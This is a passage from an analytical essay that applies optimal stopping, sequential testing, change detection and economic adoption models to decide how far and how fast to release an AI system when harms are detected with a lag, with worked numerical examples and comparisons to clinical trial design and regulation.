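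Suppose the safety test in the running example catches only 30% of harmful systems of the new type, with the same rate of false alarms. After a test without an alarm, the developer puts the probability of harm at 0.059, but it is actually 0.18. Its release rule now loses 0.62 per cycle, and four blind cycles cost 5.68, compared with 3.2 for ignoring the test and holding. Alarms also fall from 32% of tests to 22%, which the developer could easily mistake for an improvement in safety (own arithmetic).

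The developer can confirm that the test still works only by comparing its results with actual harm from the new model, which becomes visible after the full detection lag. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating their check from time to time, but describe this as a coarse guard that doesn't model how the relation changes. Until then, the developer has to judge how far its past experience applies. Suppose the test's sensitivity is either still 80% or has fallen to 30%. During the blind cycles, releasing when the test raises no alarm is then better than holding only if the developer is at least 69% confident that the sensitivity is still 80% (own arithmetic).

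## Optimal stopping models: how large a pilot, when to expand, when to withdraw

Early signals can shorten the wait for evidence, but a developer still has to decide how many people use its system in the meantime and when to act on the evidence. Both decisions are problems of optimal stopping, the theory of when to stop observing and act. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) explains that at each point the decision maker compares the value of stopping immediately with the expected value of continuing.

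Continuing is worthwhile only if a result could change the action. Write a for an action and y for a result that nobody has seen yet. The value of information, or the expected gain from seeing y before choosing a, is then

E[maxₐ E(payoff | a, y)] − maxₐ E(payoff | a),

where the outer expectation runs over the possible results. For the fully informed planner in the running example, this was 16 − 0 = 16 over 20 cycles. A pilot can capture this gain only in the cycles left after its result arrives, and it exposes some users to the risk until then.

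### A 5% pilot in the running example

Suppose a pilot gives access to a share s of users, and both the benefit and the damage are proportional to that share. After d cycles the developer knows for certain whether the system is harmful. It then either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it, and withdrawal ends the damage at once. The expected payoff is

V(s, d) = s · d · (b − μh) + (T − d) · (1 − μ) · b.

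In the example, b − μh = −1 and (1 − μ)b = 0.8, so a 5% pilot is worth −0.05d + 0.8(20 − d) = 16 − 0.85d. Releasing to everyone at the start and withdrawing if harm appears (s = 1) is worth 16 − 1.8d. These figures are my own arithmetic, as are the tables and examples below unless they name a source.

| Detection lag, in cycles | 5% pilot | Immediate full release, with later withdrawal | Never releasing |
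|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 12 | 5.8 | −5.6 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.4 | −12.8 | 0 |

A pilot is better than never releasing up to a lag of about 18.8 cycles, while immediate full release is better only up to about 8.9. With a pilot, each extra cycle of lag loses 0.85, of which 0.80 is benefit that users go without while the developer waits and 0.05 comes from the pilot itself. With immediate full release, each extra cycle loses more than twice as much.

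The best plan also depends on how likely harm seemed at the start. If that probability is μ and the lag is four cycles, immediate full release is worth 20 − 56μ and the pilot 16.2 − 18μ. Full release is therefore best if the probability of harm is below 10%, a pilot is best between 10% and 90%, and holding is best above that. Lengthening the lag to 16 cycles makes holding best above 40%, but full release is still best only below 10%. That threshold stays the same because each cycle of full release during the lag breaks even at a 10% probability of harm, however long the lag is.

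### When a small pilot reveals nothing

If every pilot gave a certain answer, the best one would have a single user. Rare harms rule this out. Suppose that one cycle of full release of a harmful system leads to λ reports on average, and that reports arise independently. When the developer decides whether to expand, only the harms from the pilot's first cycle have had time to surface. The pilot therefore misses a harmful system with probability e^(−λs). If that happens, the developer releases to everyone and loses 9 per cycle for another four cycles. With a lag of four cycles, the expected payoff is

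12.8 − 4s − 7.2e^(−λs).

The 12.8 is the value of 16 informed cycles, 4s is the expected loss during the pilot, and 7.2 (0.2 × 36) is the expected loss if the pilot cannot detect harm. The payoff is highest when s = ln(1.8λ)/λ.

| Reports per cycle if a harmful system has full release (λ) | Best pilot | Its payoff | Payoff of a 5% pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 5.2% | 12.6 | 12.6 |
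| 1,000 | 0.75% | 12.8 | 12.6 |

In the first row, the 5% pilot does worse than immediate full release, which is worth 8.8. It delays the benefit by four cycles and has only a 39% chance of detecting a harmful system, when it would need at least 47% to be worth running. (These figures ignore reports from the pilot's later cycles, which would arrive soon after expansion and allow a somewhat earlier withdrawal.)

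The best share varies almost fortyfold across the table, but in every case the best pilot would produce about three to eight reports in its first cycle. A developer choosing the size of a pilot should therefore start from the number of reports it would expect if the system were harmful. A fixed percentage may be far too small for a rare harm and needlessly large for a common one.

The same trade-off appears in medicine. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) restates a model that the statistician Anscombe proposed in 1963. Doctors have N patients to treat and two treatments to compare. They give each treatment to half of the patients in a trial, then give the apparently better one to everybody else. Suppose that one treatment is better than the average of the two by ε and the other is worse by ε. Compared with giving everyone the better treatment, a trial of n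 patients has an expected loss of

εn + 2ε(N − n) · P(wrong choice),

which follows from the model's payoffs (own arithmetic). A longer trial raises the first term and lowers the second. When many patients are waiting outside the trial, a wrong choice would affect more people, so a larger trial is justified. This is the two-batch problem from bandit theory, except that the doctors can end the first batch whenever the results justify it.

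### Wald's sequential test

Checking results as they arrive usually allows an earlier decision than fixing the number of observations in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, does this for two competing hypotheses. It keeps a running score, the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are under one hypothesis than the other. The test ends when the score reaches either of two boundaries.

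Suppose a harmless system is followed by one serious harm per million users per cycle, from causes unrelated to it, and a harmful system by two. If a user-cycle is one person using the system for one cycle, the score is

(number of reports) × ln 2 − (millions of user-cycles).

Each report adds about 0.69 to the log-likelihood ratio because it is twice as likely if the system is harmful. Each million user-cycles subtracts 1 because a harmful system would produce, on average, one more report than a harmless one over that time. Boundaries at ln 19 and −ln 19, or about ±2.9, keep the chance of each type of error at roughly 5%. The test takes about 7 million user-cycles on average if the system is harmful and 9 million if it is harmless. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 16 million.

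Hampson and Jennison, in *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (2013), trace the literature on optimal tests back to a 1948 proof by Wald and Wolfowitz. They proved that, among tests with the same error rates, Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average under each of the two hypotheses. Error rates don't reflect how serious a mistake would be. An analyst can account for that by working backwards from the last possible decision, as in the Markov decision processes of reinforcement learning. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) shows that this method produces an exact table of when to stop if each patient's outcome is simply a success or a failure.

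### Results still in the pipeline

Wald's test assumes that each result arrives before the next observation begins. Doctors could meet this condition by waiting for each patient's outcome before treating the next, but Hardwick, Oehmke and Stout warn in *New Adaptive Designs for Delayed Response Models* (2006) that this can make an experiment take too long. In practice, recruitment continues, so at any time some patients have received treatment but have no result yet. Statisticians call them pipeline patients, and their pending results are the medical equivalent of outstanding feedback.

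Hampson and Jennison illustrate the difficulty of stopping a trial when results are delayed. Their example is a cholesterol trial that measures each patient's main outcome four weeks after treatment begins. Suppose the test statistic reaches 2.4, above the stopping boundary of 2.3, and the doctors end the trial. About 16 patients have started treatment but have no results yet, and when those results arrive, they lower the statistic to 2.1. It is then unclear whether the doctors can claim that the treatment works.

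In Hampson and Jennison's solution, the doctors stop recruiting when the statistic crosses a boundary, but they wait for all the pipeline results before making the final decision. They then compare the complete data with a second threshold, set before the trial began. In the design for the cholesterol trial, this threshold is well below the upper stopping boundary, so a modest fall in the statistic does not overturn a positive result.

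Late results still reduce the benefit of checking early. How much depends on r, the delay divided by the time needed to recruit the largest permitted number of patients. With no delay, a design with five analyses needs 34% fewer patients on average than a fixed trial with the same error rates, and a design with three needs 30% fewer. With three analyses, the saving falls to 22% at r = 0.1. By r = 0.25, about half of the original saving is gone. A developer that planned to add users steadily over 16 cycles, with results arriving four cycles late, would have an r of 0.25.

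The pipeline patients make the trial larger but rarely change its conclusion. In two-stage designs with r = 0.3, their results turn a correct conclusion into a wrong one in fewer than 0.5% of trials and correct a wrong one in at most about 1%. They matter far more in close cases. If the treatment has no effect but the trial stops with its statistic exactly on the upper boundary, the pipeline results prevent a false positive 54% of the time.

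Shortening the pipeline can help more than refining the test. Hampson and Jennison cite a trial design in which halving the recruitment rate and measuring the outcome at 12 weeks instead of 26 cut the number of pipeline patients from 208 to 48. They also find that using an early measurement correlated with the final outcome recovers some of the efficiency lost to delay, and that monitoring keeps more of its advantage when a quick decision is part of the aim. However, *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential Trials for Repeated Measurements* (Baayen, Blanche and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods for delayed outcomes as less well established than those for immediate ones.

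In these trials, a patient in the pipeline has usually finished the treatment or will finish it on a fixed date. But when a developer stops admitting users to an AI pilot, existing users keep using the system, so waiting for the outstanding results adds exposure as well as time.

### Whether to monitor at all

*A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) weighs the benefit to future patients against the cost of the trial, both measured in money, instead of using error rates. A trial has up to three stages. Doctors first recruit patients before any results are in, then recruit while results arrive, and finally stop recruiting and wait for results from patients already recruited.

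In the middle stage, the value of being in the trial is

B = max{G, −c + E[B′]}.

Here G is the expected value of stopping recruitment, waiting for the pipeline results and then adopting the better treatment. The cost of one more pair of patients is c, and B′ is the value after the next result arrives. This version leaves out discounting and any benefit to the trial's own patients. Doctors keep recruiting as long as the second term is larger. Solving the equation backwards gives the boundaries at which they should stop.

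The best plan depends on what the doctors believe before the trial. If they are confident about which treatment is better, they should adopt it without a trial. If they are close to undecided, they should start a trial and monitor it. For beliefs in between, the best plan may be a small trial of fixed size, in which recruitment ends before the first result arrives. In one illustration by Chick and colleagues, this intermediate range existed when the delay before the first result was long enough to recruit 1,000 pairs of patients, but not when it was long enough to recruit only 500.

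They applied the model to a trial of drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold an artery open. The actual trial recruited 1,058 patients in about seven months and followed them for a year. Recruitment ended before any one-year results came in, so monitoring those results could not have ended it earlier. Once the delay is as long as the recruitment period, sequential testing can no longer reduce the sample size. Hampson and Jennison's figures show that much of the reduction is lost at delays well short of that.

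Chick and colleagues then simulated a trial that could recruit up to 2,000 pairs, at the real trial's pace of 907 pairs a year, to guide the treatment of two million future patients. For doctors who were nearly undecided at the start, monitoring was worth about $20 million more than a fixed trial of the original size and about $10 million more than the best trial whose size was chosen in advance. The pipeline results overturned the provisional conclusion in no more than 3% of cases.

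Slower recruitment increased the advantage of monitoring, because fewer patients were in the pipeline, but it reduced the total value of the trial. This may not mean that faster enrolment is better for an AI pilot. In this application, Chick and colleagues gave no weight to benefits or losses for the trial's own participants, and a pilot's participants are the people a harmful system would hurt.

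Very small trials were never the best choice in the stent example. Any trial delayed the adoption decision by at least a year, and a few patients could not provide enough information to justify the delay. The same holds in the running example, where waiting four cycles forgoes 3.2 in expected benefit whether the pilot has fifty users or five million.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Clinical trials usually end with a decision to adopt or reject a treatment, but an AI developer can keep learning after release and reverse its decision. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) combines learning before and after release in one model. A planner starts with an estimated probability that a product is good for society and updates it as news arrives. Before launch, the planner abandons the product if the probability falls to a lower cutoff, launches it if the probability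 rises to an upper cutoff, and keeps testing in between. After launch, learning continues, possibly at a different speed, and the planner withdraws the product if the probability falls to a third cutoff.

The phase before launch is Wald's problem, except that launching is worth more because the planner can still withdraw. This option adds little value if harm is detected too late. In the running example, without the option to withdraw, full release is better than never releasing if the probability of harm is up to 10%. Being able to withdraw raises that threshold to 36% with a lag of four cycles, but only to 12% with a lag of 16.

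In the model, a company earns the same profit from a good product as from a harmful one, so without regulation it would launch immediately and never withdraw. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies. Under liability, the company pays a charge for as long as a harmful product is on the market. Under withdrawal regulation, an authority removes the product once the evidence against it is strong enough. Under authorisation, an authority controls both launch and withdrawal, while the company decides how much testing to do first.

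If the company captures the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the damage from a harmful one leads it to make the right decisions at every stage. If much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability makes the company test too little and withdraw too early. Henry and colleagues conclude that regulators should then drop liability and set lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal. When the outside benefit is smaller, the best policy sets both standards at the levels the planner would choose and adds some liability. Without that liability, the company would spend too much on testing in the hope of getting approval.

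Liability and withdrawal rules can also lead to different launch dates, even if both would remove a product at the same level of evidence. When testing is cheap, a company facing compulsory withdrawal launches later than one facing liability, because it wants stronger evidence first so that the product will stay on the market longer.

These conclusions depend on evidence arriving continuously and with noise. The model could represent a detection lag only as slow learning after launch. A harm that produces no evidence for a year and then a great deal would be a different problem, because no cutoff could prompt the planner to withdraw during that year.

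Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become known only once they are under way. They identify conditions under which a regulator should commit in advance not to review its approval.

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask who should look for harm, and name AI among the technologies they have in mind. A company with limited resources can spend some of them on investigating possible harm, but this lowers its chance of developing the product successfully. The regulator can investigate only after the product is on the market. The efficient arrangement is for whichever of them can investigate more cheaply to do most of the work.

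Figueroa and colleagues show that the fines, investigation budgets and powers to ban that make the regulator act efficiently also remove the company's reason to investigate. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so evidence of harm would only bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such a product. The company could avoid the ban by showing how harmful its product is, but the fine would then take all the profit. To get more early investigation, the rules have to make the regulator's later decisions less efficient.

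Two of their assumptions limit how far this applies to AI harms that are detected late. They treat products as hard to modify once a harm is identified, but a developer can often retrain a model or restrict its use. Their main model also sets both profit and harm to zero while the regulator investigates, so it leaves out the damage that accumulates during a detection lag. Including that damage would strengthen the case for the company to investigate early.

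### When to replace one model with another

A developer with a working system may also have to decide when a new model is ready to replace it. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, study an organisation that gains access to a new source of data. The challenger is a new model that can use this data, unlike the existing model (the incumbent), but it starts with few examples to learn from. At each decision point the organisation can switch to the challenger, discard it or keep collecting data.

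Suppose n examples arrive per cycle, and the challenger's advantage over the incumbent after t cycles is

G(t) = g* − g₀(nt)^(−α).

Here g* is the advantage with unlimited data, g₀ measures how far below that level the challenger starts, and α is the speed of learning. Waiting improves the challenger but leaves fewer cycles in which to use it, so the best time to switch maximises (T − t) · G(t). The organisation should stop at the first cycle in which one more cycle of learning would no longer make up for one less cycle of use. For a long horizon, that time is approximately

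t ≈ [g₀αT / (g*n^α)]^(1/(1+α)).

An organisation should therefore wait longer if the horizon is long or the challenger starts far behind, and switch sooner if data arrive quickly or the eventual advantage is large. In this version of the model, the costs of data and switching determine only whether switching is worthwhile, not when to switch.

An organisation rarely knows g* or α in advance. Digalakis and colleagues prove that its average loss per cycle, compared with perfect foresight, still approaches zero if it stops after a time proportional to about T^(2/3) and reliably recognises clear cases for switching or discarding. Its total loss then grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

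One study compared three rules for evaluating a challenger model against an incumbent, using 705,302 loans from the lending platform LendingClub. The incumbent used seven facts about each loan and borrower, and the challenger used 29. The organisation had eight decision points, and the amount of new data doubled from one to the next. A rule that projected the challenger's recent improvement into the future did almost as well as perfect foresight would have. A rule that considered only current performance sometimes discarded a promising challenger after a noisy early result. Evaluating the challenger once, at a fixed time, worked well only if that time was about right.

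The theory treats each batch of data as usable when it arrives, although a borrower may take years to default. We can add a lag by assuming that data become usable d cycles late, which makes the problem the same as before but with d fewer cycles. With α = 1, a horizon of 20 cycles and a challenger that needs two cycles of data to match the incumbent, the best time to switch is after 6.3 cycles if there is no lag. With a lag of four cycles, the best time is after 9.7 cycles, and the total gain from switching, before costs, falls by 28%. The switch comes slightly less than four cycles later because a shorter remaining horizon justifies less learning.

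The model also measures the challenger only by its expected financial gain. An organisation that followed the formula could switch to a challenger that made better predictions but caused harms nobody had yet seen. The delay in discovering those harms would start at the switch.

### Detecting a change after release

A pilot cannot reveal a harm that begins after the pilot ends. Users may find new ways to misuse a system, or a change elsewhere may make its mistakes more dangerous. A developer deciding when to withdraw in such cases has to notice that a previously acceptable rate of harm has risen.

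The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It uses the score from Wald's test but never lets it fall below zero. For a rate that may rise from one to two harms per million users per cycle, the score is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + N(t) ln 2 − U(t)),

where N(t) is the number of reports in cycle t and U(t) is the number of users in millions. The developer raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold. Without the floor at zero, a long safe period would build up a large negative score, and later harms would have to cancel it before they could trigger an alarm.

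A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Statisticians use two main criteria for this trade-off. Shiryaev's criterion requires a prior probability for when the change will happen, and minimises the average delay in detecting it while capping the chance of a false alarm. In the standard version, the best rule raises an alarm once the probability that the change has already happened is high enough. CUSUM is optimal under Lorden's criterion, which needs no prior. This criterion sets a minimum average time between false alarms and minimises the average delay in the worst case, whenever the change happens and whatever the earlier data looked like.

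Lorden's criterion seems better suited to unfamiliar harms from AI, because a developer has little basis for saying when one might begin. But both criteria measure delay in time or observations and weight every unit equally, even though each further unit exposes more people when the number of users is growing.

Suppose the alarm threshold is ln 1000, or about 6.9. After the rate doubles, the score rises by an average of 2 ln 2 − 1 ≈ 0.386 per million user-cycles. Reaching the threshold takes about 6.9/0.386 ≈ 18 million user-cycles, during which about 36 harms occur. Half of these would have occurred at the old rate. The total doesn't depend on the number of users, because more users produce the required evidence sooner. Detection takes about 18 cycles with one million users and about a fifth of a cycle with 100 million.

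A reporting lag removes this advantage of scale. If reports arrive four cycles late, the developer raises the alarm four cycles after the harms that justify it, and the system causes further harm in the meantime. The delay adds 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 harms with one million users and 800 with 100 million.

| Users | Cycles to alarm without a lag | Cycles to alarm with a lag of 4 | Harms before the alarm, with the lag |
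|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17.9 | 21.9 | 44 |
| 5 million | 3.6 | 7.6 | 76 |
| 20 million | 0.9 | 4.9 | 196 |
| 100 million | 0.2 | 4.2 | 836 |

The threshold needs some adjustment for scale. At the old rate of harm, a threshold of ln 1000 allows at most about one false alarm per 3,200 million user-cycles. That is one in 3,200 cycles with one million users but one in 32 cycles with 100 million, or roughly one every four years if a cycle lasts six weeks. To keep false alarms as rare over time as in the smaller system, the developer would have to raise the threshold by ln 100. Reaching it would then take about 60 harms instead of 36, still far fewer than the 800 that the lag adds.

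### How far to expand before the reports arrive

At first, expansion helps a developer detect harm much sooner. Going from one million users to five million brings the alarm forward by about 14 cycles and adds 32 harms. Going from 20 million to 100 million brings it forward by less than one cycle but adds 640 harms. Once the reporting lag makes up most of the time to an alarm, adding users provides almost no extra safety information before the alarm.

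A developer could therefore limit the number of users at each stage according to the lag. If it wants the lag to add no more harms than must occur to gather the evidence, the limit in this example is 18/d million users, where d is the lag in cycles. That allows 4.5 million users with a lag of four cycles and 18 million with a lag of one. Halving the lag doubles the number of people who can use the system without increasing the harm that occurs before reports arrive. The limit also applies to an algorithm that sets rollout percentages from incoming reports, because it cannot respond to reports that have not arrived.

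The length of each stage also matters. If the harm rate had doubled, the developer should expect to wait about 7.6 cycles for an alarm with five million users. If it doubled the number of users every cycle while waiting, the four cycles of lag would add 2 × (5 + 10 + 20 + 40) = 150 harms, compared with 40 at a constant five million. Receiving few reports in the first cycle after an expansion does not justify another expansion, because those reports are about the smaller group of users who had access before.

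## Economic models of how fast to adopt AI

The stopping models treat the size of a release as one developer's decision. Economists have asked how quickly a whole society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their models include a social planner who counts all benefits and damages, whoever they fall on. The difference between the planner's choice and a company's own choice is what regulation would have to correct. The models' results differ sharply. In one, it is best to spread adoption over decades, while in another it can be best to release AI to everyone at once to find out whether it is harmful.

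### Waiting for a disaster that may never come

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one. The new technology's quality grows at a rate of g_N per year, faster than the old one's rate of g_O. There is a probability μ of a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses and from then on damages every sector that uses it. Each of these sectors has a probability η of being unable to switch back, and the rest can switch immediately. One of the paper's examples is secondary education, where it may be impossible to withdraw language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

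If there is going to be a disaster, it arrives at a rate of λ per year, so a λ of 0.05 means an average wait of 20 years. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and the planner's belief changes according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

With a λ of 0.05, a belief that starts at 20% falls to 8.4% after 20 quiet years and 3.3% after 40 (own arithmetic). This is the same inference from silence as before, except that the evidence builds up with time, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, but they argue that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption.

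Write Q_O and Q_N for the quality of the two technologies, ρ for the annual discount rate and h for a sector's damage as a multiple of what it produces with the new technology. If the new technology suits every sector equally well and h is at least 1, the planner should adopt it in a sector when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, μλ is the rate at which the planner expects a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector will then be stuck. The bracket is the present value of a stuck sector's losses, which are the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds the output of the new one. Sectors with little potential for damage adopt first. Others follow, slowly at first and then faster, as the quality gap widens and μ falls.

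### Why faster progress can slow the best rollout

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and the expected wait for it is 20 years. If it happens, half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it, and damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The two adoption paths cross when their condition is applied to individual sectors (own arithmetic).

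| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Faster growth makes the first adoption happen earlier, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner, but it delays later adoptions because damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at one unit a year and grows at 2.6% has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is 500. With faster growth, more of the technology's value also lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of it. As the growth rate, g_N, approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

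This result holds only if damages are large. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where damage is smaller than the technology's output. The example also depends on the discount rate. At 6% instead of 4%, full adoption would take 31 years with the slower technology and 24 with the faster one, which reverses the order (own arithmetic). Rapid progress in AI therefore does not by itself justify a slower rollout, even if the possible damage is large.

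Private companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, the damage a company bears is the square root of the damage to society. Full adoption comes after about 30 years instead of 43 with the slower technology, and after 40 instead of 59 with the faster one (own arithmetic). Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

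A tax at the same rate in every sector can delay adoption but can't correct the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose a regulatory sandbox that bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves companies in other sectors free to adopt it. They prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation when companies ignore part of the damage. The regulator must know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous.

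### Learning only from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that wider adoption makes harm more likely to be discovered. His model has two periods. In the first, the planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, the chance that a signal reveals this before the second decision is also x.

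Suppose first that adoption is reversible. If the planner adopts fully, the first period has an expected payoff of b − μh. In the second, the planner withdraws a harmful system and keeps a harmless one. Full adoption is worthwhile if

b − μh + δ(1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < (1 + δ)b/(h + δb).

Gans's January 2024 draft prints the threshold's denominator as h − δb, but its own inequality gives h + δb. In the running example, with b = 1, h = 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, the correct threshold is 17.8%. The printed formula gives 21.5%, so using it would wrongly lead to release at a 20% probability of harm. Without learning, the threshold would be b/h, or 10% (own arithmetic). The prospect of learning can therefore justify a release that the planner expects to do harm in the short run.

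The best choice is always full adoption or none. If the probability of harm is 20%, the absence of detected harm justifies continuing only when the chance of detection is above the 56% worked out earlier. A first release would therefore have to reach at least 56% of users. A smaller release exposes people to risk without producing evidence strong enough to change the second decision.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner can't reduce it in the second period. A partial release is then useful because it may reveal harm while committing only some of the users. In the running example, with Gans's two periods, full adoption is best if the probability of harm is below 5.4%. At 10%, the best first release covers half of the users, and above about 12% it is best not to release (own arithmetic from the draft's payoffs). The draft's formula puts this last limit at 14%, but partial releases between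 12% and 14% have a negative expected payoff.

Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning", because it means that harm is discovered with some fixed probability even if nobody has adopted AI. He compares the two kinds of learning with a case where the planner can't learn anything. A planner is optimistic if they would adopt AI without further information, and pessimistic if they would not.

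| How the planner learns | Effect on first-period adoption if reversible | Effect if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab | None | Slower if optimistic, none if pessimistic |

The pessimist in the top right cell speeds up adoption only if the probability of harm is low enough for good news to change the next decision. In the reversible column, learning never slows adoption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the research, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head" when only real-world use reveals harm.

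Gans also considers spending to limit damage from AI, for example on cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs. When adoption is reversible and society learns by doing, this spending partly replaces learning, because discovering a harm is worth less if the harm is smaller. When adoption is irreversible and learning happens in a lab, the spending makes early adoption more attractive. He recommends supporting several AI architectures so that users can switch if a regulator discovers harm in the dominant one.

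### Adding a detection lag

Neither model includes a harm that goes unnoticed through one or more decisions but is discovered in time to affect a later one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everybody sees the disaster when it strikes, and a sector that can switch back suffers no damage. As η approaches zero, adoption is therefore optimal under their condition as soon as the new technology is better, however likely a disaster is. If a disaster took five years to notice, even sectors that can switch back would suffer five years of damage. The planner would also learn more slowly, because 40 years with no disaster detected would rule one out only in the first 35.

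In Gans's model, a harmful system does damage in the first period before anyone knows about it. Any signal arrives with a lag of one cycle, in time for the second decision. A harm that produces no signal by then becomes known only at the end of the second period, when no decisions remain. If every signal came one period later, learning would have no value and the threshold would drop to 10%.

A version with many periods can include a lag. Suppose full release reveals after d cycles whether the system is harmful. The developer then withdraws a harmful system and keeps a harmless one indefinitely. The discounted expected payoff is

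[(b − μh)(1 − δ^d) + (1 − μ)bδ^d] / (1 − δ),

where the first term covers the blind cycles and the second covers everything afterwards. Full release is better than never releasing if

μ < b / [h(1 − δ^d) + bδ^d].

The table gives this threshold for b = 1 and h = 10 (own arithmetic, as are the other figures under this heading).

| Detection lag, in cycles | Threshold at δ = 0.95 | Threshold at δ = 0.99 |
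|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a lag of one cycle and a discount factor of 0.95, it can be worth releasing a system that is more likely than not to be harmful. The developer loses one bad cycle at most and keeps the benefit of a harmless system for good. With a very long lag, the threshold falls to b/h, as if the developer could never learn anything. At the running example's 20% probability of harm, full release is better than never releasing up to a lag of 11 cycles. (A pilot may be better than either, as the stopping models showed.)

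The threshold also depends on how many later periods there are in which to use the information. With a lag of one cycle, it is 69% here but 17.8% in Gans's two-period model, which has only one such period. A discount factor of 0.95 per six-week cycle is steep, because it reduces the value of a benefit by about 36% for each year of delay. It makes most sense as an allowance for the chance that another system will soon replace this one. A developer that expects its system to last longer could use 0.99 and would have more reason to release early.

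When the lag is short, h(1 − δ^d) is roughly proportional to h × d, so reducing the damage per cycle helps about as much as reducing the lag. With a lag of four cycles, the threshold is 0.37. Halving the damage raises it to 0.57, and halving the lag raises it to 0.53. A developer that can't detect harm sooner could get a similar result by restricting the most dangerous uses of its system.

### Pilots, taxes and approval

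Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that society learns from use, but in their model a small release can be highly informative. If a share s of the population takes part in a beta test (their term for a pilot), the probability of obtaining information is

π(s) = (s/κ)^α

for s below κ, and 1 above it. Here κ is the smallest share that guarantees an answer, and α is a number below 1, so the first users contribute the most. Suppose κ is the whole population. If α is 0.5, a 1% pilot has a 10% chance of producing information, and a 25% pilot has a 50% chance. If α is 0.1, the 1% pilot already has a 63% chance. Gans's assumption corresponds to an α of 1, which gives that pilot a 1% chance.

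When the planner expects a release to do more harm than good in the short run, the best pilot with this κ is

s = (αΛ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of everybody. Λ is the expected future gain from having the information, divided by the expected loss from including everyone in the test. In the running example, a four-cycle test leaves 16 cycles in which to use the result, so Λ is (16 × 0.8)/(4 × 1) = 3.2. The best pilot is then 6% of users if α is 0.02, 28% if it is 0.1, and everybody if it is 0.5 (own arithmetic). Guerreiro and colleagues treat α as given, and a developer would need to estimate it before it could use the formula.

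The model also distinguishes short-run from long-run effects. Harm in the first period equals long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so even a successful test leaves some uncertainty. The error is meant to reflect consequences that emerge only later, but it leaves out the bias that comes from late reports. A detection lag always makes harm look too small, whereas a symmetrical error that averages zero is equally likely to make it look too large. In the running example, damage of 10 per cycle appears as zero in the first four cycles.

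Most of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* concerns how a government could get a private developer to make the planner's choice. Liability for damage, which Henry and colleagues also studied, achieves this if the developer and society agree about the risk. But if society puts the probability of harm in the running example at 20% and the developer puts it at 5%, society expects damage of 2 per cycle while the developer expects to pay only 0.5, so the developer releases a system that brings in 1 per cycle (own arithmetic). Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a company can't pay more than it has.

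A regulator that sets a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the damage, also has to know how optimistic the developer is. Optimism affects how much of the harm the developer expects to suffer itself and how likely it thinks a test is to end in approval, and the tax has to correct for both. If the regulator asks, the developer can reduce its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is. A single tax rate based on the average developer leads some developers to run pilots that are too large and others to run pilots that are too small.

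Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. In the first stage, the regulator either allows full release or limits the developer to a pilot of the size the planner would choose. In the second, it uses the pilot's results to decide whether to approve wider release or order withdrawal. The developer's beliefs no longer matter, because a developer that is more optimistic than society will always release to as many users as it is allowed. A tax could achieve the same result only by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the efficient number of users, so it would effectively be a limit on users.

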